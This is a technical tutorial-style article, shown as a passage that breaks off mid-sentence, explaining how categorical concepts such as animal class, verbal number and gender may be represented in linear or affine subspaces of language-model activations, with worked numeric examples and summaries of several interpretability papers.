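# Linear Subspace Representations of Categorical Concepts in Neural Network Activations

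## Activations, categories and the claim that concepts are linear

A neural network processes an input by computing a series of long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about attributes of the input. Many of these attributes are categorical concepts, meaning that they have a fixed set of values that exclude one another. For example, an animal is a mammal, a bird or a fish, and a verb is singular or plural. The linear subspace hypothesis holds that a network represents each such concept in a linear subspace, which is a flat, low-dimensional part of the space of activations. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, state a strong form of the hypothesis, in which some linear subspace contains all of the information about the concept. If that is right, a few simple vector operations should be enough to read a category from a network,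 delete it, or switch it to another value.

### From activations to output probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It does this in successive stages called layers, and each layer computes a vector of $d$ numbers, called an activation, for every token position. In current models, $d$ is usually in the thousands. The model predicts the next token directly from the final activation, which is the one at the last token position after the last layer.

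For this step the model stores one further vector per token in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. It takes the dot product of the final activation with each unembedding vector, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The outcome is the token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $h(x)$ is the final activation for the text $x$, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of token $y$, then

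$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h(x)\cdot u_y)}{\sum_{v}\exp(h(x)\cdot u_v)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the text "He is the" gave $h = (2, 1)$, and the vocabulary held three words: "king" with unembedding vector $(1, 1)$, "queen" with $(1, -1)$ and "table" with $(-1, 0)$. The logits are 3, 1 and −2, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax denominator, so the ratio of "king" to "queen" is $\exp(h\cdot(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}})) = e^2$, or about 7.4. For a given activation, this ratio depends only on the difference between the two unembedding vectors.

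All this holds only at the last layer. An activation from an earlier layer still has to pass through the remaining nonlinear layers, so the formula guarantees nothing about it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses this limit. To study earlier layers, researchers usually train a probe, a separate classifier that takes activations as input and predicts the value of a concept.

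### Subspaces and projection

The span of a set of vectors is every point you can reach by scaling and adding them. A single vector spans a line through the origin, and two vectors that point along different lines span a plane. A linear subspace is a span, so it always contains the origin. An affine subspace is a linear subspace shifted away from the origin by a fixed offset. In *MAxBench*, a benchmark for concepts with many values, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) write an affine subspace as the set of points $Lq + b$, where the columns of the matrix $L$ are perpendicular unit vectors that give the directions, $q$ holds the coordinates along them, and $b$ is the offset. The distinction matters in practice because three points for mammal, bird and fish determine a plane, and in a space of thousands of dimensions that plane will almost never pass through the origin.

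Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their dot product is zero. The orthogonal projection of a vector $v$ onto a subspace is the point in the subspace nearest to $v$. If perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_m$ span the subspace, the projection is $(v\cdot b_1)b_1 + \dots + (v\cdot b_m)b_m$. The remainder, $v$ minus its projection, is perpendicular to every vector in the subspace.

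Guerner and colleagues illustrate this with a plane in which the horizontal coordinate encodes which verb a word belongs to and the vertical coordinate encodes its number. "Walks" is at $(1, 1)$, "walk" at $(1, -1)$, "goes" at $(-1, 1)$ and "go" at $(-1, -1)$. The vertical axis is the concept subspace for number. Projection onto it sends "walks" and "goes" to $(0, 1)$ and "walk" and "go" to $(0, -1)$, which preserves number but removes the identity of the verb. Subtracting the projection from the original vector leaves a remainder that contains only the verb's identity, so "walks" and "walk" both leave $(1, 0)$. Replacing every vector with its remainder is the simplest way to erase a concept. The concepts in a real network need not line up with the coordinate axes, but the projection formula works for a subspace at any angle.

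### Three kinds of concept

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, separate three cases that call for different treatment. One is a binary contrast, such as male and female, for which English has matched pairs of words like "king" and "queen" that differ in gender and in little else. An earlier paper by Park, Choe and Veitch, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, based its whole formal account on such pairs.

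A yes-or-no feature, such as "is an animal", also has two values but no natural pairs. The word "dog" has the feature, while "flower" and "car" lack it, and neither is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". Park and colleagues therefore extended the account from matched pairs to features, using a definition based on the model's outputs.

Other concepts have $k$ values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. One can split such a concept into yes-or-no features, one per value, or into contrasts, one per pair of values, so four animal classes give four features and six contrasts. Neither the features nor the contrasts are independent. Exactly one of the four features is true of each animal, and a step from mammal to bird followed by a step from bird to fish equals a step from mammal to fish. The $k$ values therefore need at most $k-1$ dimensions.

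Researchers choose the list of values, and their choice can matter. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define social gender as binary to compare their results with earlier ones. Guerner and colleagues formally give verbal number three values: singular, plural and "not applicable", for words such as "consternation". The subspace they then estimate has one dimension, the number that singular and plural alone would need. Some words also have no fixed label. "Walked" is singular or plural depending on its subject, and the French adjective "marron" can be masculine or feminine.

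### Word vectors and the gender subspace

The idea that concepts are linear predates today's language models. It came from word embeddings, which give each word a single vector whatever its context. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that pairs of words related in the same way differ by roughly the same vector. For example, "man" minus "woman" is roughly "king" minus "queen". One can therefore solve the analogy "man is to woman as king is to what?" by taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man", adding "woman" and looking for the nearest word.

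The evidence from word analogies was weaker than it looked. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) found that in 93% of cases the word nearest to the computed point was the third word of the puzzle ("king", in this example). The method works only because its users exclude the query words from the possible answers. Even then, Linzen could solve 70% of the puzzles about plurals by ignoring the difference vector and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word, and 45% by moving in the opposite direction. For plurals, a good score may show only that "banana" lies close to "bananas". Across all categories, though, the standard method got about 60% right, 36 percentage points more than the nearest-neighbour shortcut, so the difference vectors did contribute something.

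Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used the differences between paired words to find a gender subspace. They took 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News and computed the difference vectors of ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man and Mary–John. The ten vectors were not parallel, because words have several senses (one can "man the station" or "grandfather" a regulation) and each pair has its own associations. So they computed principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component, which they called the gender direction, accounted for far more of the variation than any other. For random vectors, the decline from one component to the next was much more gradual. Among occupations, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she" on the she–he axis, and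 "maestro" and "skipper" furthest towards "he". To remove the bias from words that ought to be neutral, they subtracted each word's projection onto the gender direction.

Their method also accepts sets of three or more words and returns a subspace of any dimension, but they tried it only on pairs. They also assumed, without testing it, that gender bias lies in a linear subspace. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) named this assumption the linear subspace hypothesis in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They tested it by building non-linear versions of the method with five different kernels, functions that let a linear procedure find curved structure. None did noticeably better than the linear original, and Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well.

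The wording of the hypothesis grew stronger over time. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that their direction "largely captures gender". In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), the hypothesis was that a subspace "(fully) contains" the information about gender bias, and the paper extended the notion to any concept. Vargas and Cotterell cite two papers from 2019 which found that gender bias remains in word vectors after the gender direction is subtracted. This suggests that the one direction Bolukbasi and colleagues removed does not capture all of the bias, though a larger subspace might do better.

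### Why one direction is not enough

Since 2022 most researchers have used the name "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers with the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes the usual picture, in which an activation is the sum of a few concept vectors from a large set. The activation for "Paris" might combine vectors for France, capital cities and art, but not baseball.

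A single direction suits a concept with two values. As Appapogu and colleagues note, one direction is often enough to steer whether a model refuses a request. A concept with three values is harder to handle this way. Suppose a network placed mammal, bird and fish along one line, at positions −1, 0 and 1. A probe could still tell them apart. If it gives a point at position $t$ the scores $-2t-1$ for mammal, 0 for bird and $2t-1$ for fish, the right value has the highest score at all three positions. But neither direction along the line steers towards bird, because moving right raises fish's score relative to bird's and moving left raises mammal's score relative to bird's.

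The line also imposes an order, with bird between the other two and mammal twice as far from fish as from bird, although nothing about the animals justifies this order or spacing. In a plane, the three values can sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, where each has its own direction pointing away from the other two. Four values can be arranged in the same way in three dimensions, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. If a concept's values have a natural order, a different shape might suit them, such as a line or a curve for years or a circle for days of the week.

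Park and colleagues state in their conference slides that "a linear direction can only encode a binary concept". This is too strong as a claim about decoding, as the probe above shows. It makes sense, though, because they require that moving along a direction change the probability of the target concept alone.

### Four separate claims

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis "is not one hypothesis but a family". The same is true of its subspace version. Someone who writes that a network represents animal class in a subspace $S$ may mean any of the following:

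1. A probe that receives only the projection onto $S$ can predict the value.
2. A probe that receives only the remainder, outside $S$, does no better than always guessing the most common value.
3. The model uses $S$: a change to the projection changes the output accordingly.
4. The values sit inside $S$ in a particular shape.

Decoding from inside the subspace is the easiest of these to establish. Naowarat and colleagues call the probe's accuracy there retention. No subspace can hold more linearly decodable information than the full activation space, so setting $S$ to the full space maximizes retention, and the claim is not very informative unless $S$ is small. The result also depends on how the researcher labels the values. Lee and colleagues discuss a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, which was trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted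 the stones into black and white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that sorted them into the current player's and the opponent's reached 99%.

Even if a subspace captures a concept well, the rest of the activation space may also contain information about it. Naowarat and colleagues used two methods to estimate gender and profession subspaces in BERT, an older language model. Both methods gave subspaces that retained as much information about the concept as the full space, but with one of them, a probe could still recover much of the same information from the remainder. A network may hold several copies of a concept, in which case no single subspace is its only location.

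The test outside the subspace can also mislead in the other direction. Guerner and colleagues return to their example of verbs in the plane and imagine text in which 70% of the verbs are "goes", 30% are "walk", and the other two forms never occur. The horizontal coordinate now predicts the number of every verb, since "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. A probe on the remainder would therefore predict number perfectly, even though the vertical axis is the correct subspace by construction. To break this correlation before measuring anything, they recombine projections and remainders that never occur together in the text.

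A probe cannot establish whether the model uses the subspace, because it shows only that the information is available. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers edit the activation, let the model continue and look at the output. Guerner and colleagues did this with one-dimensional subspaces in two language models. They could control whether the next word was singular or plural, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

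The claim about shape is the most specific of the four. Park and colleagues argue that the values of a simple categorical concept form a simplex, which is a segment for two values, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. Even if the other three claims are all true, they don't determine the shape, since a probe can separate the corners of a long, thin triangle as well as those of a regular one.

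Lee and colleagues ask anyone who makes one of the four claims to name the model, layer, concept and data, because results do not automatically carry over from one combination to another. The mathematical results they survey concern the last layer, where the softmax formula applies. In the experiments, linear structure is mostly clearest, and interventions most effective, in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list the reason for this as an open problem.

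## The subspace spanned by differences between values

The simplest way to get from a categorical concept to a subspace is to average the activations for each value and see how the averages differ. These averages are the class means. Take three animal classes in a space with only three coordinates, and suppose the class means are

$$\mu_{\text{mammal}} = (1,0,4),\qquad \mu_{\text{bird}} = (0,1,4),\qquad \mu_{\text{fish}} = (-1,-1,4).$$

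Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but the geometry works in the same way.

### Counting the differences

Three values have three pairwise differences, ignoring sign. Mammal minus fish is $(2,1,0)$, bird minus fish is $(1,2,0)$, and mammal minus bird is $(1,-1,0)$. The third difference is the first minus the second, so only two of the three are linearly independent.

Ten values have 45 pairwise differences, and most of them are redundant in the same way. For $k$ values, pick one value $b$ as a baseline and subtract its mean from each of the others, which gives $k-1$ difference vectors. Any other difference follows from them, because the baseline cancels:

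$$\mu_i - \mu_j = (\mu_i - \mu_b) - (\mu_j - \mu_b).$$

So the span of all the differences, the difference subspace, has at most $k-1$ dimensions. The equation holds for any baseline, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect the subspace. With fish as the baseline, the two vectors are $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,2,0)$, and with bird they are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,-2,0)$. Both pairs span the plane of the first two coordinates. The individual vectors do change with the baseline, so "the mammal direction" is ambiguous without a stated baseline.

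Subtraction also removes whatever all the values share. Each mean has a 4 in its third coordinate, so every difference has a 0 there. The model may still use the shared part. For example, the 4 might encode that the word names an animal, in which case the difference subspace would separate mammals from fish but not animals from tables.

### Linear and affine versions

The example contains three objects that are easy to confuse. The span of the means is the whole three-dimensional space, because the three means are linearly independent. The span of the differences is the plane of the first two coordinates. The affine subspace through the means is that plane shifted by the average of the means, $(0,0,4)$, so it does not contain the origin. In general, the span of the means has one more dimension than the span of the differences, unless the affine subspace passes through the origin.

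Now take a new activation, $(0.6, 0.1, 4.3)$, and project it onto each.

| Project onto | Dimensions | Projection | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span of the means | 3 | (0.6, 0.1, 4.3) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Span of the differences | 2 | (0.6, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 4.3) |
| Affine subspace through the means | 2 | (0.6, 0.1, 4) | (0, 0, 0.3) |

Projecting onto the span of the means leaves this activation unchanged, so it doesn't isolate any part of it. Projecting onto the difference subspace keeps the part that varies between animal classes and removes the third coordinate. The affine version restores the shared value of 4 in that coordinate and removes only the 0.3 by which this activation differs from it.

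(Projecting onto $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,2,0)$ separately and adding the results gives $(0.68, 0.58, 0)$, which is wrong, because those two vectors are not perpendicular.)

Projecting an activation onto the affine subspace doesn't change which class mean is nearest. The squared distances from the activation to mammal, bird and fish are 0.26, 1.26 and 3.86 before projection, and 0.17, 1.17 and 3.77 after. Each falls by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 component that the projection removes, so mammal is still nearest. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that in general, directions outside the affine subspace add equally to the distance from every mean. This holds for ordinary distance, but if activations within a class spread out more in some directions than in others, a good classifier first has to rescale the space.

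The projected point is also a weighted average of the means, with weights of 0.7 for mammal, 0.2 for bird and 0.1 for fish. The weights add up to 1, but they describe the point's position relative to the means and aren't necessarily the model's probabilities for the three values.

Researchers differ over which version to call the concept's subspace. Naowarat and colleagues define it as a span, while Appapogu and colleagues allow an offset and tested how much the offset matters. They drew random points from a recovered subspace, moved a model's activation towards each point while the model answered an unrelated prompt, and scored the output from 0 to 2. A high score required fluent, relevant text that mentioned the concept and covered many of its instances. On all four language models tested, subspaces centred on the mean of the concept's activations scored higher than the same subspaces centred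 on the origin. This makes sense if the shared part encodes "animal", since a point near the origin lacks that part.

A control sampled around the mean in all directions, not only those in the subspace. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, it scored 1.39, not far below the 1.54 to 1.59 of the affine methods. Most of the benefit on that model came from sampling around the mean. On the other three models, the control did much worse, so the subspace's directions mattered too.

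### When the means form a simplex

The $k$ means are the corners of a simplex exactly when the $k-1$ differences from a baseline are linearly independent, which means the difference subspace has the full $k-1$ dimensions. In the example, $(2,1,0)$ and $(1,2,0)$ point along different lines, so the means form a triangle. The triangle isn't equilateral, because fish is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ from each of the others, while mammal and bird are $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart.

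The differences between k means span fewer than k − 1 dimensions when the means are affinely dependent. Three means on one line span one dimension instead of two, four at the corners of a square span two instead of three, and seven weekday means on a flat circle would span two instead of six.

Means estimated from real data almost never line up exactly, so the number of independent differences is nearly always $k-1$ if the space has enough dimensions. It is more useful to measure how much of the variation lies in each dimension. Appapogu and colleagues stack all the pairwise differences into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the stacked vectors' total squared length they account for. In the three-mean example, the leading direction is $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, with 75% of the total, and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ has the other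 25%. Keeping only the leading direction would put fish at −1.41 and both mammal and bird at 0.71, because the entire difference between mammal and bird lies along the discarded direction.

Full rank is a weak property, since almost any three points form a triangle. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) studies a much more restrictive property, which appears only when several concepts vary at once.

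### Several concepts at once

Suppose every animal word is also either singular or plural, and that singular adds $(0,0,0.5)$ to the activation while plural adds $(0,0,-0.5)$. Singular mammals are then at $(1,0,4.5)$ and plural mammals at $(1,0,3.5)$, and the average of the two is the class mean $(1,0,4)$. The six combinations of class and number are the vertices of a triangular prism. Mammal minus fish is $(2,1,0)$ for both singular and plural words.

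This is the additive model. For $m$ concepts with values $z_1,\dots,z_m$, the activation is

$$a(z_1,\dots,z_m) = u_0 + u_{1,z_1} + u_{2,z_2} + \dots + u_{m,z_m},$$

with a common offset $u_0$ and one vector for the value of each concept. Trager and colleagues proved that a set of vectors has this form if and only if the difference between any two of them does not depend on the values they have in common. So the claim that "mammal minus fish" is one vector, the same for singular and plural words, is exactly the claim that activations add up.

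The individual vectors are not unique. One can add any vector to all three animal vectors and subtract it from both number vectors without changing any activation. Requiring each concept's vectors to sum to zero makes them unique, and their span is then the concept's difference subspace. In the example, the offset is $(0,0,4)$ and the animal vectors are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,-1,0)$. Trager and colleagues conclude that the origin has no universal meaning and that it's better to think of meanings as points in an affine space.

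If each of $m$ concepts has $k$ values, there are $k^m$ combinations, but under the additive model their representations span at most $1 + m(k-1)$ dimensions. For example, ten concepts with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, whose representations span at most 41 dimensions.

There is some evidence that networks use this. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. Each process had a three-dimensional state. Tracking all the joint states takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes $5 \times (3-1) = 10$. Each token combined the outputs of all five processes, so the data did not mark the processes as separate. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance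 in the activations fell to about 10, and the networks represented the processes in orthogonal subspaces. Networks with 480-dimensional activations, which had room for the joint representation, gave similar results. The separate representation loses information when the processes remain correlated given the observed tokens. Even then, the networks learned it first and added dimensions only gradually.

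For real text, Trager and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, or embeddings. They replaced the embedding of each attribute–object phrase with the sum of two averages, one for the attribute and one for the object. On the MIT-States dataset, this cut the number of vectors from 28,175 to 360, and the share of images matched to the right phrase rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a second dataset, that share fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The additive version therefore lost little accuracy, though accuracy was low to begin with.

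Averaging can introduce an error even when the additive model is exactly true. Suppose that 90% of the mammal words in a dataset are singular and 90% of the fish words are plural. The class means become $(1,0,4.4)$ and $(-1,-1,3.6)$, and their difference is $(2,1,0.8)$, which leans towards the number direction. Averaging within each combination of class and number, then weighting the combinations equally, removes the error.

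### When differences depend on context

Reweighting does not help if the difference itself changes with context. Trager and colleagues give the example of "green house". Next to most nouns, "green" adds a colour, but "house" can change what "green" means. An image generator given the sum of the average vectors for "green" and "house" produced green-coloured houses.

In the three-mean example, suppose the mammals stay where they were but the singular and plural fish swap positions, so that singular fish are at $(-1,-1,3.5)$ and plural fish at $(-1,-1,4.5)$. The class means do not change, so mammal minus fish is still $(2,1,0)$ on average, but the difference is $(2,1,1)$ for singular words and $(2,1,-1)$ for plural ones. The third coordinate now helps to tell mammals from fish if we know whether the word is singular or plural, but the difference subspace does not include that direction. The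 differences between class means still span at most $k-1$ dimensions, but the differences in particular contexts can span many more.

Work on steering, which adds a vector to activations to change the output, suggests that this happens in practice. The added vector is often the mean of many individual differences between paired activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) ranked 36 datasets, each for a two-valued behaviour, by how well such vectors worked. In the top six, the individual differences pointed in much the same direction as their mean, while in the bottom six they were scattered or even orthogonal to it. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found across 50 concepts and four language models that the direction that most promotes a concept's words varies substantially between contexts. They measured effects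 on the output, so their result does not show that the class means themselves fail to add up.

### A theorem about unseen combinations

Why would a network learn an additive structure at all? One answer is that it needs one to recognise new combinations of familiar things, such as a person sitting on a cat. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, turned this into a theorem. They consider a fixed image encoder and train one linear probe per concept on some of the possible combinations. They then impose three conditions:

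- **Divisibility:** the probes leave a region of the space for every combination of values.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any permitted training set classify all combinations correctly, including those they never saw.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

The theorem covers $m$ concepts with two values each and probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. The training sets are either all sets of $2^{m-1}+1$ combinations of values, just over half of the total, or all sets containing one combination and the $m$ others that differ from it in a single concept. Under these assumptions, every embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, and the difference vectors of different concepts are orthogonal.

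Additivity alone does not guarantee that a probe will correctly classify a combination missing from its training data. Suppose a red square is at $(0,0)$, a blue square at $(2,0)$, a red circle at $(1,1)$ and a blue circle at $(3,1)$. The colour difference is always $(2,0)$ and the shape difference always $(1,1)$, so the points are additive and form a slanted parallelogram. Gradient descent on separable data tends towards the boundary farthest from both classes. If the colour probe is trained without the blue circle, that boundary is $x - y = 1$, which puts the blue circle on the correct side. If the red circle is left out instead, the boundary is $x = 1$, which passes through the red circle. If the shape difference were $(0,1)$, the points would form a rectangle, and training on any three corners would give the boundary $x = 1$.

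The general proof uses the sets built around one combination:

1. In such a set, only one training point has the minority value of a given concept, so that point must lie exactly on the margin, where the probe's score is +1 or −1.
2. Stability makes the probe the same for all these sets, and every combination is the minority point in one of them. So the score of every combination is +1 or −1, whatever its other attributes.
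3. The probe's weight vector is parallel to the shortest segment between the two classes. Given step 2, this segment has to join two combinations that differ only in the concept concerned. Flipping that concept therefore always adds the same vector, which makes the embeddings additive.
4. Flipping any other concept leaves the score unchanged, so its difference vector is perpendicular to the weight vector.

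The converse also holds in the two-valued case: additive embeddings with orthogonal differences are enough for the probes to transfer.

The claim of "requires" in the paper's title depends heavily on stability. Uselis and colleagues construct embeddings that linear probes classify perfectly but that are far from additive. Exact agreement between all permitted training sets is an ideal that no real model is likely to meet, so they measured how close existing models come to it. They used encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn from images with text, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. The main datasets vary between four and seven concepts independently, such as shape, size, colour and position.

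They estimated each value's vector by averaging and computed $R^2$, the share of the variance that sums of these vectors explain, where 1 means perfectly additive. The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. These scores are for whitened embeddings, which are rescaled to vary equally in all directions. Without whitening, a single dominant concept can inflate the score. In one artificial example, embeddings with no information about the second of two concepts scored 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

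The results for orthogonality were closer to the prediction. The average absolute cosine (0 for perpendicular vectors) was about 0.09 to 0.12 between vectors of different concepts, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 within a concept. In an untrained encoder, the average across concepts was 0.32, so training seems to bring the vectors of different concepts closer to perpendicular. Even so, 0.09 to 0.12 is higher than the average for two random directions, which is only about 0.03 in a space of 768 dimensions, a typical size for these models.

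Models with a higher $R^2$ also classified unseen combinations more accurately when the probes were trained on 10% of all combinations. This fits the theorem, but it is a correlation across models, and better-trained models might score higher on both measures.

The theorem does not constrain how the values of a single concept are arranged, because it concerns concepts with two values, and two points can only form a line segment. Uselis and colleagues show that linear probes for $m$ concepts need at least $m$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts have eight combinations. One dimension per concept can be enough if the concept's values are spaced along a line. With $k$ values per concept, the probes need $1 + m(k-1)$ dimensions only if each must give one fixed score to every match and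 another to every mismatch. In one CLIP model, one dimension accounted for 95% of the variation among six object sizes, and four dimensions accounted for that much among ten vertical positions. Concepts without a natural order generally needed more dimensions.

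## Defining the subspace by its effect on model outputs

Class means show where activations lie, but a direction that separates the means may have no effect on the model's output. Park and colleagues therefore define the vector for a value by how adding it to the final activation changes the output probabilities. They use this definition and the softmax formula to derive a length for each vector, a simplex for each categorical concept, and a formula for projecting tokens onto the span of the differences between these vectors.

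### One space for activations and tokens

The final activation $h(x)$ and the unembedding vectors $u_y$ both have $d$ coordinates, but they belong to different spaces. A steering vector is in the activation space, while $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$ is in the unembedding space. These two vectors don't necessarily point in the same direction, and angles in either space may not be meaningful.

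Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, explain why. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every activation by the inverse of its transpose, $A^{-\top}$, leaves every logit unchanged. In the earlier example, "king" is at $(1,1)$, "queen" at $(1,-1)$, "table" at $(-1,0)$ and $h = (2,1)$. Tripling the second coordinate of each unembedding vector and dividing that of $h$ by three leaves the logits at 3, 1 and −2. But "king" and "queen", which were perpendicular, now have a cosine of −0.8. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the output probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

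When the coordinates of the activation space change, a steering vector and the weights of a linear probe transform by opposite rules. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* proves that no fixed way of converting one into the other works in all coordinate systems. The conversion requires an inner product, which is a choice of how to measure lengths and angles.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose an inner product based on the meanings of concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. For example, language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French and male or female. A causal inner product makes the difference vectors of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

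Such an inner product also connects the two spaces. A steering vector for gender must have a positive dot product with the gender difference between tokens and a zero dot product with the difference vector of every separable concept. If there are $d-1$ separable concepts whose difference vectors, together with the gender difference, span the space, these conditions determine the steering vector up to its length. The gender difference satisfies the same conditions once the inner product converts it into a vector for activations, so it then has the same direction as the steering vector.

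To estimate a causal inner product, Park, Choe and Veitch assume that knowing one concept's value for a random vocabulary word says nothing about the value of a separable concept. Learning that a word is French, for instance, does not help to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the options but still leaves $d$ numbers free. The authors say they have no principle for setting these numbers, and they use the simplest choice, which amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors:

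$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1/2}(u_y - \bar u), \qquad \ell(x) = \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{1/2}\,h(x).$$

Here $\bar u$ is the average unembedding vector and $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ the covariance matrix over the vocabulary. Subtracting $\bar u$ lowers all logits for a given text by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In the example, whitening moves "king" to $(0.71, 1.22)$, "queen" to $(0.71, -1.22)$ and "table" to $(-1.41, 0)$, and it gives the same result if one starts from the tripled coordinates. (The three points now form an equilateral triangle, but whitening does this to any three points in a plane that are not on one line. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions.)

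The effect of whitening depends on the model. Park, Choe and Veitch compared 27 two-valued concepts, such as singular–plural and English–French. In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product already made most separable pairs nearly perpendicular, although whitening improved the result. In Gemma-2B, only the whitened dot product reflected the meaning of the concepts. Later work, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), has adopted the whitened space.

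### What steering must change and what it must leave alone

In Park and colleagues' theory, each value $w$ has a fixed set of tokens $\mathcal Y(w)$. The set for "mammal" includes "dog" and "cats". A concept is subordinate to another if the tokens for all its values belong to the set for a single value of the other. The contrast between dog and cat is subordinate to the feature "is a mammal", and the contrast between parrot and eagle is subordinate to the concept {mammal, bird, fish}. The contrast between dog and eagle is not subordinate to the contrast between mammal and bird, because dog falls under mammal and eagle falls under bird.

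A vector $v$ is a linear representation of a two-valued concept $W$ if adding any positive multiple of $v$ to any activation has two effects:

1. It raises the probability of $W$'s target value.
2. It leaves unchanged the probabilities of every concept that is causally separable with $W$ or subordinate to it.

For a contrast between subordinate concepts, such as "dog" and "cat" under "mammal", the second condition applies to their relative probabilities. Steering towards "mammal" makes both "dog" and "cat" more likely, but it must not change the odds between them.

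Park, Choe and Veitch had considered only separable concepts. The newer definition adds subordinate concepts because a vector for "animal" that also favoured mammals over birds would mix "animal" with "mammal".

### Why every mammal has the same dot product

Under this definition, Park and colleagues show in Theorem 4 that if the feature "is a mammal" has a linear representation $v$, then every mammal token has the same dot product with $v$, and all other tokens share a single lower one. The proof uses only the fact that adding $v$ to an activation multiplies the odds of token $y_1$ over token $y_0$ by $\exp\big(v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))\big)$.

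1. Take two mammals, "dog" and "cat". The contrast between them is subordinate to "is a mammal", so steering must not change their odds. The exponent is therefore zero, and the two tokens have equal dot products with $v$.
2. Take two tokens that are not mammals, such as "robin" and "table". The contrast between them is subordinate too, because both fall under "not a mammal". They also have equal dot products with $v$.
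3. Take one mammal and one non-mammal. Steering must raise the odds of the mammal, so its dot product is higher, by the same positive amount for every such pair.
4. Move the origin of the token space so that the non-mammals have a dot product of zero.

A single origin works for all features if $d$ of them have linearly independent vectors, because that gives $d$ equations for the $d$ coordinates of the origin. In practice, Park and colleagues use the average token as the origin, which is reasonable because most words do not belong to any given category and should project to about zero.

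Five tokens with four coordinates each are enough to illustrate the theory:

$$\text{dog} = (1,0,0,1),\quad \text{cat} = (1,0,0,-1),\quad \text{robin} = (0,1,0,0),\quad \text{trout} = (0,0,1,0),\quad \text{table} = (0,0,0,0).$$

A vector for "mammal" must have equal dot products with "dog" and "cat", so its fourth coordinate is zero. Its dot products with "robin" and "trout" must be zero, so its second and third coordinates are also zero. It therefore lies along $e_1 = (1,0,0,0)$. Similarly, "bird" must lie along $e_2 = (0,1,0,0)$ and "fish" along $e_3 = (0,0,1,0)$.

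### From directions to differences

So far each value has only a direction, because any positive multiple of $v$ satisfies the definition equally well. But the difference between two vectors also depends on their lengths. Theorem 4 provides a natural length $b_w$, the dot product of the unit vector for $w$ with any token that has the value $w$. Park and colleagues set the length of $v_w$, the vector for $w$, to $b_w$. Every token with the value $w$ then projects onto the tip of $v_w$. In the example, the three vectors are $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$.

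We can now subtract one value's vector from another's. The difference $v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{mammal}}$ is a linear representation of the contrast between mammal and bird under the two-part definition.

The lengths also make it possible to relate a category to its subcategories. In the example, the vector for "animal" must have the same dot product with all four animals and zero with "table", which gives $v_{\text{animal}} = (\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$. It is perpendicular to $e_2 - e_1$, but it would not be perpendicular to $e_2 - 2e_1$. Theorem 8, on hierarchical orthogonality, states four such relations for features that have vector representations:

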